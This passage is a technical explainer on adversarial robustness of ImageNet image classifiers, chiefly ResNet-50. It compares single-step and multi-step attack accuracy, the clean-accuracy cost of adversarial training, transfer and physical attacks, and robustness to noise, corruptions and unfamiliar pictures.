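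A colour value that starts at its original level rises by 2.67 levels in the first step if the gradient's sign is positive. If the sign stays positive, the second step takes the value to the limit of 4 levels, where it stays. If the sign turns negative after the first step, the second step returns the value to its original level and the third takes it 2.67 levels below. The three steps add up to 8 levels, just enough to cross the permitted range.

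Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, and so does the parameter update. With three attack steps, an epoch therefore takes about four times as much computation as in ordinary training, and twice as much as in single-step training. Liu and colleagues trained their ResNets for 95 epochs, equivalent to about 380 ordinary ones, compared with 90 for PyTorch's original ResNet-50 weights. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, describes this extra computation as the reason the method is hard to apply to larger networks and datasets.

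### Three robust ResNet-50s

Liu and colleagues compared their ResNet-50 with two older ones. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained one in 2020 for a study of transfer learning, and the other comes from the library *Robustness (Python Library)* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). All attacks in the table have size 4/255 and use the same 1,000 pictures.

| ResNet-50 from | Clean accuracy, all 50,000 pictures | Clean accuracy, 1,000 pictures | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
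|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 66.1% | 67.0% | 44.5% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| Salman and colleagues | 64.2% | 65.5% | 46.7% | 42.1% | 36.9% |
| Robustness library | 62.9% | 63.4% | 42.7% | 34.3% | 30.9% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 75.9% on the full validation set, so the three networks lose 9.8, 11.7 and 13.0 points of clean accuracy. Salman and colleagues' network scores two to three and a half points higher under all three attacks than the network that loses the least clean accuracy. That is a small lead for 1,000 pictures, though testing the networks on the same pictures makes it more believable than separate samples would.

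*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists AutoAttack results of 34.96% and 29.22% for the two older networks, about two points lower. These figures appear to come from 5,000 pictures, so they are probably the better estimates.

### Reading the curve

Engstrom and colleagues published the best numbers for accuracy at several attack sizes, having trained one ResNet-50 at 4/255 and another at 8/255. They give two nearly identical figures for each attack size, and the table uses the lower. The attack evidently has multiple steps, because the result at 4/255 is close to the accuracy Liu and colleagues measured for the library's network under PGD and far below that network's FGSM accuracy.

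| Attack size ε | Ordinary training | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.13% | 62.42% | 47.91% |
| 4/255 | 0.03% | 33.38% | 33.03% |
| 8/255 | 0.01% | 12.73% | 19.52% |
| 16/255 | 0.01% | 1.37% | 4.82% |

The robust networks' accuracy starts lower and falls more gradually. The network trained at 4/255 loses about 7 points per level up to 4/255 and about 5 points per level from 4/255 to 8/255, with no abrupt drop at the training size. It keeps some robustness to somewhat larger attacks, but almost none at 16/255, four times the training size.

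The robust network becomes more accurate than the ordinary one at a very small ε. Under PGD at half a level, the two ordinary convolutional networks for which Tang and colleagues give figures got at most 36.6% of their initially correct pictures right. Liu and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 got 38.7% of all pictures right even at 4 levels. By a rough estimate, the robust network moves ahead well before half a level. The ordinary ResNeXt-50 lost 68 points over the first 0.6 levels even under FGSM, and at that rate it would lose an initial ten-point lead after about a tenth of a level.

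An ℓ2 test gives another point near the start of the curve. Liu and colleagues' network kept 56.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 size of 0.5. Changing each colour value by no more than a third of a level limits the ℓ2 size to 0.5, so the network should keep at least about 56% accuracy at an ε of a third of a level. An ordinary picture file cannot hold changes smaller than one level, so the ordinary ResNet-50 is the better choice only where nobody is attacking it.

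The accuracy curves of an ordinary and a robust network can cross a second time under single-step attacks. The ordinary Inception v3 levelled off under FGSM, with 39.0% accuracy at 4/255 and 36.7% at 16/255. The robust ResNet-50's accuracy is 44.5% at 4/255 and still falling, by an average of 5.6 points for each 1/255 increase in attack size. At that rate, it would drop below the Inception v3's accuracy at about 5/255. A test using only FGSM at 8/255 could therefore rank an ordinary network above a robust one, even though a strong attack of that size leaves the ordinary network with almost no accuracy.

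### Choosing the training size

The networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255 are equally accurate against an attack of 4/255, so a test at that size alone would not distinguish them. Doubling the training ε from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers accuracy against smaller attacks, by 14.5 points on unaltered pictures, and raises it against larger ones, by 6.8 points at 8/255 and 3.5 points at 16/255.

Liu and colleagues saw the same thing with two ResNet-152s, their own and one from an earlier study that had been trained on larger attacks. The paper gives the size of those larger attacks as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the earlier network was 41.0% accurate and theirs was 46.7%, but at 8/255 the earlier network was more accurate.

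Training on very small attacks may not reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) trained ResNet-50s on 100 of the ImageNet categories with ℓ2 attacks of several sizes. The second column of the next table shows how much each colour value would change if the attack were spread evenly over the picture, assuming colours on the 0-to-1 scale.

| ℓ2 size in training | Spread evenly, in levels | Clean accuracy |
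|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.00% |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 79.28% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 77.16% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 74.30% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 69.88% |

Training on attacks of the smallest size did not lower clean accuracy, and it raised accuracy under an attack of that size from 45.92% to 73.60%. Clean accuracy fell only when training used larger attacks. These results come from an easier task and a different distance measure, so they support the general pattern but not any particular threshold for the full ImageNet task.

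### Why one step becomes a better test

On Imagenette at 8/255, the ordinary ResNet-50 was 89 points more accurate under FGSM than under a ten-step attack. The three robust ResNet-50s at 4/255 were 5 to 8 points more accurate under FGSM than under PGD, and 10 to 12 points more accurate than under AutoAttack.

The training procedure explains most of this. If the first gradient step leads to an image with low loss, the attack computes a new gradient there and takes a second step. If that step reaches an image with high loss, the parameter update lowers the loss there too. After many batches, few high-loss images remain that the first gradient doesn't point toward.

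As a result, the loss changes almost linearly within the limit, which agrees with the ImageNet linearity measurements described earlier. So FGSM finds a change almost as harmful as the one PGD finds.

Single-step accuracy still overstates how robust these networks are, and it can rank networks with similar scores in the wrong order. A Wide ResNet-50, which has more channels than ResNet-50, scored 51.8% under FGSM, compared with 51.3% for ResNet-101, but under AutoAttack it scored 39.3%, compared with 42.2% for ResNet-101. The gap between FGSM and AutoAttack accuracy tends to be smaller in more robust networks. Swin-L, a large Transformer and the most robust network tested, dropped only from 65.9% to 62.3%.

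### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust error is the share of pictures a network gets wrong under attack. It includes pictures the network misclassifies even without an attack, and pictures it classifies correctly until a change of at most ε causes a mistake. Croce and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255 show how adversarial training changes the relative sizes of these two groups.

| ResNet-50 | Wrong without an attack | Right, but an attack succeeds | Right under attack |
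|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.5% | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Salman and colleagues | 36.0% | 29.1% | 35.0% |

Training on multi-step attacks cut the second part by 47 points and added 12.5 points to the first part. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is.

Papers on robustness often don't report this loss of clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found that the robust ones had clean accuracy 8.5 points lower on average. The largest loss was 20.5 points, equal to the difference in clean accuracy between PyTorch's original ResNet-50 and the one that Wong and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM.

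The measured loss in accuracy depends on the ordinary network chosen for comparison. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 scores 12.1 points lower than PyTorch's original weights, which Bunzel used, and 16.8 points lower than PyTorch's newer weights. The newer weights are more accurate because of a longer training recipe, so part of the 16.8-point gap comes from that recipe and not from training on adversarial pictures.

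### Is the cost unavoidable?

In 2019, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent, at least for some kinds of data. Bunzel summarises their result as a proof that the trade-off is inherent and does not come from poor training. A similar, invented example shows how this can happen.

Suppose each picture has one of two labels, +1 or −1. One strong feature has the value +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A weak feature alone is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 300 times the label, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum therefore matches the label 99.87% of the time.

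If an attacker changes every feature by 0.06, each weak feature averages −0.03 times the label, and the sign of their sum is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes and is still right for 95% of examples. A classifier that uses the weak features can therefore have 99.87% clean accuracy but almost no robustness, while one that ignores them can have 95% accuracy with or without the attack. More training data would not help, because the weak features are informative on clean examples but easily reversed by the attack.

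Something like this seems to happen in photographs. Liu and colleagues blurred pictures by removing their finest detail and measured how much detail a network needed to classify each one correctly. On their scale, the ordinary ResNet-50 needed 32.1 and the robust one 22.8. The robust network relies more on coarse shapes, so it probably loses some useful information in fine textures.

But the example doesn't prove that image classifiers must lose accuracy to become robust. A person still recognises a dog after a change of 4/255, so both versions of the picture contain the information needed to classify them. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that accuracy and robustness can be reconciled under a more suitable definition of robustness.

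The other explanation is that today's networks are too small, or have too little data, for the harder task of fitting a box of pictures around each photograph instead of one point. If size is the problem, larger networks should lose less accuracy, and they do in Liu and colleagues' results. The clean accuracies in the table come from the full validation set, and the AutoAttack figures come from 1,000 pictures at 4/255. ConvNeXt is a newer type of convolutional network that borrows design ideas from Transformers.

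| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Loss in points | AutoAttack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 9.8 | 34.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3% | 70.4% | 6.9 | 42.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 5.8 | 46.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2% | 76.1% | 7.1 | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | 6.2 | 60.1% |
| Swin-S | 83.2% | 75.8% | 7.4 | 55.6% |
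| Swin-B | 83.4% | 76.8% | 6.6 | 57.3% |

The loss shrinks with size in all three families, most clearly in the ResNets.

Evidence for the role of training data comes mainly from CIFAR-10. The top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, which trained with 300 million additional synthetic pictures, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The much smaller ordinary network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy, so a gap of about one point remains. Nobody has shown a comparable result on ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 robust networks that Bunzel examined used no extra data.

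At least part of ResNet-50's loss of clean accuracy looks avoidable, because several changes to training have raised both robustness and clean accuracy. If these networks had already reached a fixed limit, any gain in robustness would have lowered clean accuracy. It is still unknown how much of the loss would remain with a much larger network and far more data.

### What the training recipe adds

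Liu and colleagues tested several common techniques by adding them one at a time to the adversarial training of Swin-S.

| Techniques used | Clean accuracy | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| RandAugment | 74.5% | 55.7% | 49.7% |
| RandAugment and Mixup | 76.4% | 60.4% | 54.9% |
| The same, with label smoothing | 76.9% | 61.4% | 55.4% |
| The same, with weight averaging as well | 76.6% | 61.5% | 55.6% |

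Mixup produced most of the improvement, adding 5.2 points of accuracy under AutoAttack and 1.9 points on clean pictures. The gains from label smoothing and weight averaging were five and two pictures out of 1,000, too few to mean much. Weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, did not help. At its strongest setting, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 55.4% to 53.7%.

In ordinary training, Mixup lowered the worst-case score and label smoothing mostly made single-step attacks less effective. Here, by contrast, the FGSM and AutoAttack results rose together, by 7.7 and 6.9 points. This is probably because adversarial training tends to overfit the attacked versions of the training pictures, and augmentation gives the network more variety to learn from.

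Pre-training saved time but added little robustness. A Swin-B that started from ordinary ImageNet-21K weights reached 57.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 57.3% from a random start, but it got close to that level after 100 passes through the data instead of 300. Starting from SimMIM, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, gave 55.9%. A ViT-B that started from the weights of CLIP, a network that learned from pictures and their captions, reached only 42.8%, compared with 49.7% without CLIP's weights.

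It is uncertain how far these findings apply to ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues chose Transformers for the comparison because they considered some of the techniques unsuitable for ResNets. Their ResNet-50, trained with much the same augmentation, was less robust than the one from 2020.

*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and reports 67.1% clean accuracy, with 38.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 12.6% at 8/255. The clean accuracy and the 4/255 result are each about three points higher than those Croce and colleagues list for Salman and colleagues' network. The paper's main method also trains the network to recognise labelled parts of objects, which raised all three figures by another 0.7 to 1.0 points.

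### Larger networks and the current leaderboard

Depth helps a residual network more than any of these recipes does. Under AutoAttack, ResNet-152 is 46.7% accurate, 12.6 points higher than ResNet-50. Width seems to help less. The Wide ResNet-50 has more parameters than ResNet-152, but Liu and colleagues' version scored only 39.3% and Salman and colleagues' version 41.7%.

ConvNeXt and Swin do better still. ConvNeXt-S is smaller than ResNet-152 and 7.6 points more accurate under AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues credit features that ConvNeXt shares with Transformers, including larger filters, fewer activation and normalisation layers, and a first layer that divides the picture into patches. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also makes clear that training could explain the difference. The ResNets had 95 passes through the data with an older optimiser,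 while ConvNeXt and Swin had 300 with AdamW, so some of the 7.6 points may come from longer training.

The table shows selected entries from the ImageNet list that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software. All robust accuracies are for ε = 4/255.

| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L, with MIMIR pre-training | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Swin-L, Liu and colleagues | 78.92% | 59.56% |
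| 5 | ConvNeXt-L, Liu and colleagues | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 17 | RaWideResNet-101-2 | 73.44% | 48.94% |
| 25 | ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| 27 | ResNet-50, Robustness library | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| 30 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The top two differ by 0.12 points, or six pictures if the test used 5,000. RaWideResNet-101-2, a residual network adapted for robustness, is 14 points ahead of the best ResNet-50 on the list, so the residual design is not the main obstacle. The 2026 ResNet-50 with part labels has a reported accuracy of 39.1%, which would put it 23rd.

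A network's score depends on the attack used to measure it. MeanSparse adds an extra operation to a trained network. Bunzel gives a MeanSparse version of Swin-L 62.12%, which would put it first, but Croce and colleagues list it third with 58.92%. A difference in attacks probably explains the gap. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, another MeanSparse network scores 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, but an attack that replaced the extra operation with a smooth substitute in the backward pass lowered that to 73.10%.

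The leaderboard has hardly changed recently. In July 2026, Bunzel noted that its newest entry was from 2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, from November 2026, still uses the ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L that Liu and colleagues trained in 2023.

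## What the curve says about real-world robustness

A network in everyday use may face an attacker, image faults such as noise and blur, or pictures unlike the ones it trained on. A single-step curve can prove that an ordinary ResNet-50 is vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights. It gives much less information about attackers who use other methods, and hardly any about image faults or unfamiliar pictures.

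### Attackers without the network's weights

The curve measures accuracy against an attacker who can compute the network's gradients. This is often realistic for ResNet-50. Anyone can download PyTorch's weights, so if a company uses them unchanged, its attackers can run the same network. If the weights are private, the attacker needs a transfer attack from a similar network.

Kurakin and colleagues measured how often pictures attacked on one network also fool another. They used two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and an Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 pictures on each network with an attack size of 16/255, then tested the altered pictures on the other three.

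| Attack at 16/255 | Error of the attacked network | Transfer rate to the others | Error of the others on all 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Many steps away from the true label | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Many steps towards the least likely category | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The transfer rate is the share of pictures that another network also gets wrong, among those that the attacked network got right before the attack and wrong after it. It applies to an attacker who first discards every picture that did not fool their own network.

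The iterative attack did the most damage to the network it was run on and the least to the others. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks may overfit to the parameters of the network they run on. Even 9% to 15% probably overstates how well the attack transferred, because two equally accurate networks make somewhat different mistakes, so the second would have misclassified some of these pictures without the attack. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of unaltered pictures, so an error of 27% to 35% means the attack added only about 5 to 13 percentage points. FGSM added about 23 to 33 points, more than half of what it added on the network that supplied the gradient.

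The risk can also keep growing where a white-box curve is flat. When ε rose from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of pictures that fooled the attacked Inception v3 rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the other copy rose by more than 20%.

Multi-step transfer attacks can exceed the 2016 figures. Liu and colleagues used five newer attacks at 8/255. One randomly resizes and crops the picture before computing each gradient, and another smooths the gradient with a 15-pixel filter. Both make the final change depend less on details of the source network. ConvNeXts were the best source networks, and attacks transferred less well between convolutional networks and Transformers than between similar designs. Adversarial training made networks much more resistant to these attacks, and those with higher white-box robust accuracy generally resisted them better.

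### Printed objects, patches and larger changes

The curve also assumes that the network receives exactly the pixel values the attacker chose. A camera adds noise, blur and lighting changes, which can easily alter those values by more than one or two levels. *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, the 2016 paper that proposed the least-likely-class attack, describes a test in which the researchers printed attacked pictures and photographed them with a phone. The network still misclassified many of the photographs, and single-step changes survived the process better than iterative ones.

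A patch attack replaces a small area of the picture with any pattern, for example by adding a sticker. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers 5% of ResNet-50's input, but it can change the colour values there by up to 255 levels. A curve that ends at 16/255 does not cover such an attack, and a network that resists every change of 4/255 may still fail against it.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person, but for most photographs is a large change by either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 measure. They also group attacks by what the attacker is free to submit, and look for a real situation that matches each group.

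| What the attacker may submit | Example | Why a limit of ε fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| A given picture with an undetectable change | None that they found convincing | This is the closest match, but ε measures visibility poorly |
| A given picture with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter | Viewers accept cropping and added borders |
| Anything that looks genuine | A disguise that has to fool face recognition while guards watch | The guards never see the undisguised face |
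| Anything with the required content | A spam image that has to carry its advertisement | The spammer makes the image from scratch |
| Anything at all | A mask that unlocks a stolen phone | Nobody is there to be suspicious |

The 2018 paper "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" counted well over fifty papers on defences that used roughly the rules behind the accuracy curve, in which the attacker receives a random test picture and may change it by at most ε. It found no case that required an undetectable change, though it left open that one might still turn up. It also accepted that a less noticeable change can help an attacker, who may be able to deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who can't find such a change can try a more visible one.

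The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues is the stop sign. Many papers justify research on small perturbations by imagining someone who alters a sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the altered signs in one well-known experiment were far from subtle, and that the same attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method works in any light and from any angle, and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs already get covered or knocked down by accident, so a car has to cope with missing stop signs whatever its accuracy curve looks like. They make a similar point about glasses designed to fool face recognition. If a guard is also checking faces, a good prosthetic mask is more useful because it can fool the guard too.

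Low accuracy on the curve shows a real weakness, because an attacker who isn't limited to changes within ε can still choose one. High accuracy is weaker evidence of robustness, since the attacker can also choose a change that the curve does not cover.

### What attackers have done

Evidence about actual attacks suggests that attackers usually fool classifiers without computing gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

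In slides on that paper, Apruzzese describes a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The researchers found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved computing gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing websites, which showed that roughly 9,000 samples in July 2022 lay so close to the decision boundary that their classification was uncertain. An attacker whose page is already borderline may need only crude changes to evade detection.

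The database search is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it can find only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and a change of two levels is hard to notice. The argument from effort does not depend on anyone noticing or reporting attacks. If cropping a picture or covering a logo works, an attacker does not need to compute a gradient.

Later work has added little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the 2022 finding for systems that detect network intrusions, where a real attacker normally has no access to gradients. It cites no new cases, and network traffic is very different from photographs. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) is closer to image classifiers, and describes it as unclear how accuracy on altered test pictures applies to vision systems in use.

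By 2026, researchers were also using altered images to attack vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

### Random noise and adversarial changes

Ordinary noise has no attacker behind it, so a network can be very vulnerable to gradient attacks and still tolerate a great deal of noise. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured the difference on TensorFlow's pretrained ResNet-50. The network classified 70.8% of 20,480 validation pictures correctly. For each of these pictures, the program did the following:

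1. It computed one gradient at the original picture.
2. It moved the picture along that gradient, using the ℓ2 version of the single-step attack, and tested 256 lengths up to 5. Spread evenly over the picture, a length of 5 is about 3.3 levels per colour value.
3. It recorded the shortest length at which the network's answer changed.
4. It added 2,000 random perturbations, each up to ten times as long as that shortest harmful change, and checked whether any of them changed the answer.

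The network misclassified 94.2% of the pictures when they were perturbed in the gradient direction. Only 2.5% of those pictures were also misclassified under at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations. At one, two or five times the length, random perturbations caused almost no errors. Results were similar for VGG-19, an older convolutional network, with 97.1% of pictures vulnerable to the gradient perturbation and 1.4% of those also vulnerable to random ones.

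If the boundary between two categories is flat and lies at a distance d from the picture, a random perturbation of length 10d typically moves the picture only 10d/388, or 0.026d, towards it, because most of the perturbation's effects cancel. Crossing the boundary would take a draw about 39 standard deviations from the average, which would never happen in practice. The 2.5% is therefore higher than a flat boundary would allow, so for some pictures the boundary must bend or be closer in another direction than along the gradient.

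In 2019, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued that errors in noise and adversarial examples are nevertheless closely linked, because both depend on how far away the boundary is. If noise with a standard deviation of σ in each colour value causes an error rate of p, a flat boundary must lie at a distance of

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For an error rate of 1%, d is 2.33σ. The noise itself has a length of about 388σ, so it is some 167 times as long as the shortest harmful change and still causes only one error in a hundred. By this reasoning, a network that makes any measurable number of errors in noise must have adversarial examples nearby.

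The two results are compatible. Sutton and colleagues tested noise only up to ten times the length of the adversarial change, where a flat boundary would produce no errors, while the argument from 2019 concerns much stronger noise. The formula also shows why noise is a poor test for adversarial weakness. If noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest harmful change averages 0.06 levels per colour value. If training cuts those errors to one in a million, that distance only doubles, to 0.12 levels. The network would then make almost no errors in noise but would be, for practical purposes, just as easy to attack.

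This fits the results of Sutton and colleagues, who trained small networks on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. Even strong noise did not make the networks much harder to attack, and it lowered their accuracy considerably. The link is more useful in the other direction, because a defence that moves the decision boundary away should also reduce errors in strong noise, while one that only misleads the attack's gradients won't necessarily do so. Ford and colleagues therefore proposed also checking defences by their accuracy in noise.

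### Blur, weather and compression

Random noise is only one kind of fault. ImageNet-C is a standard test that applies 15 artificial faults to the validation pictures, including types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five levels of severity. It compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet:

mCE = average over the 15 faults of (network's error ÷ AlexNet's error)

Liu and colleagues' score is 100% minus a model's average error as a percentage of AlexNet's, so higher is better, but the score is not an accuracy. Their ordinary ResNet-50 scored 23.3, which means its errors were on average 76.7% of AlexNet's. The adversarially trained one scored only 15.3.

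The adversarially trained network resists attacks much better than the ordinary one, but it is less accurate on average on images with common faults. As the faults became more severe, however, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell less steeply. Liu and colleagues attribute this to severe faults destroying fine texture, which adversarially trained networks depend on less.

Tang and colleagues also found that adversarial training made convolutional networks worse on ImageNet-C but better on ImageNet-P, which measures how often a network's answer flips between slightly different versions of a picture. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 can therefore be wrong more often even though its answers are steadier.

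Other training techniques separate resistance to attacks from resistance to faults even more clearly. The scores below, from Tang and colleagues, are for the same ResNet-50 architecture on ImageNet-C. They are higher than Liu and colleagues' scores for a similar network, so they are comparable only with one another.

| Training | ImageNet-C score | Effect on worst-case score under attack |
|---|---|---|
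| Ordinary | 41.4 | |
| With AugMix | 44.3 | Lower |
| With ImageNet-21K pre-training | 42.7 | Lower |

Label smoothing raised accuracy under nearly all attacks but had a comparatively small effect under natural faults. A developer who used the single-step curve to choose a training recipe for a noisy camera could therefore choose label smoothing, which might do very little, over AugMix, which would help.

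Even the software that prepares a picture can cause errors. Tang and colleagues tested combinations of image decoders and resizing methods, which can differ between the computer used for training and the finished product. Adversarial training made convolutional networks less robust to these differences too, although people usually can't see them.

### Unfamiliar pictures

A network may also be given sharp, clean pictures that differ from its training set in style, background or viewpoint. Liu and colleagues tested their two ResNet-50s on seven sets of such pictures. They had trained one of the two adversarially, at 4/255.

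| Test | What it contains | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, meant to resemble the original test | 63.3% | 53.0% |
| ObjectNet | Objects at random angles and against random backgrounds | 17.9% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet-V | Objects from viewpoints that an attack program chose | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 categories | 23.0% | 21.8% |
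| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons and other depictions of 200 categories | 35.4% | 40.3% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Photographs that a program repainted in another style | 7.4% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard for ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on ImageNet-R and nearly doubled it on Stylized-ImageNet. In both sets, the object keeps its shape but loses its usual texture, so a network that relies on coarse shapes has an advantage. Relying on shape does not help when the outline is unfamiliar, as with a chair photographed from above. ObjectNet contains many such pictures, and adversarial training halved accuracy on it.

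Adversarial training may harm performance on ObjectNet and ImageNet-C largely by making the network less accurate in general. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 and an ordinarily trained VGG-19 have almost the same accuracy on normal validation pictures (72.4% and 72.2%) and on ObjectNet (13.0% and 13.4%). The ResNet-152 scores higher on ImageNet-R (47.2% against 27.6%) and ImageNet-C (24.4 against 11.1). Part of this lead must come from the difference in architecture, because an ordinarily trained ResNet-152 also beats VGG-19 on both tests.

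ImageNet-A should not count in this comparison. It contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so an ordinary ResNet-50 scores close to zero by design. Any network that makes different mistakes will do better, even if it is worse overall. VGG-13, for example, reaches 2.2%, although its clean accuracy is more than six points below ResNet-50's. Adversarial training had its more usual effect on the deeper networks, which were not used to select the photographs. It lowered ResNet-101's accuracy from 5.1% to 3.7% and ResNet-152's from 6.4% to 5.4%.

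### Transformers

The results for ResNet-50 do not carry over to every architecture. Tang and colleagues trained convolutional networks and Transformers with the same augmentation and number of training passes. The Transformers were generally more robust to attacks, while the convolutional networks were more robust to natural image faults. For example, ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer, was more robust than the convolutional network ResNeXt-101 under AutoAttack but less robust on ImageNet-C.

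Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8%, but ViT-B/16's only from 66.6% to 60.1%. It also slightly improved ViT-B/16's results on ImageNet-C. Tang and colleagues then trained ViT-B/16 on batches that were half attacked and half unaltered.

| ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic recipe, ordinary training | 66.7% | 30.0 |
| Basic recipe, half of each batch attacked at 16/255 | 70.0% | 42.3 |
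| Stronger recipe, ordinary training | 75.1% | 41.5 |
| Stronger recipe, half of each batch attacked at 0.5/255 | 74.7% | 48.5 |

In Liu and colleagues' results, adversarial training raised ViT-B's score on ImageNet-C from 34.3 to 36.6, but lowered the smaller ViT-S's from 32.0 to 27.8 and Swin-B's from 45.6 to 39.3. These results do not support the general conclusion that adversarial training makes Transformers more robust to all the kinds of fault tested.

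The difference may come from how accurate the ordinary network already was. Both groups' ordinary ViTs had rather low clean accuracy for their size, and Liu and colleagues suspect that attacked pictures served as extra data augmentation for them. Swin-B already had 83.4% clean accuracy, so it had less to gain from augmentation and more to lose. Mixing attacked and unaltered pictures may also matter, because Liu and colleagues did not do so. But convolutional networks still lost clean accuracy when Tang and colleagues trained them on mixed batches.

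### Uses of a single-step curve

The curve is still a useful screening test, and it takes little compute. If a network loses most of its accuracy to perturbations smaller than one level, a developer needs no stronger test to show that it is fragile. The developer can repeat the test after every change to the training recipe and save PGD and AutoAttack for the networks that pass.

The gradient attack also reveals weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. A developer who had added only random noise to the pictures in Sutton and colleagues' experiment would have judged nearly all of them safe. High accuracy on noisy pictures is therefore not evidence that the model will classify a photograph correctly after every small change, which matters even to someone who expects no attackers.

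The curve is most informative about real-world robustness when the networks being compared are otherwise similar. Tang and colleagues found that in most families, including the ResNets, larger networks were more robust to attacks, natural faults and differences in image-processing software. Within such a family, the curve and the other tests tend to rank the networks in the same order.

Across Liu and colleagues' 19 adversarially trained networks, accuracy under FGSM at 4/255 and the ImageNet-C score have a correlation of about 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Networks with higher single-step accuracy therefore tend to resist image faults better. But clean accuracy predicts the ImageNet-C score equally well, with a correlation of about 0.95, and measuring it requires no attack. The relationship also fails when the comparison includes ordinary training. An ordinary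 ResNet-50 has almost no accuracy under strong attacks at 4/255, yet it scores at least eight points higher on ImageNet-C than any of the three adversarially trained ResNet-50s.
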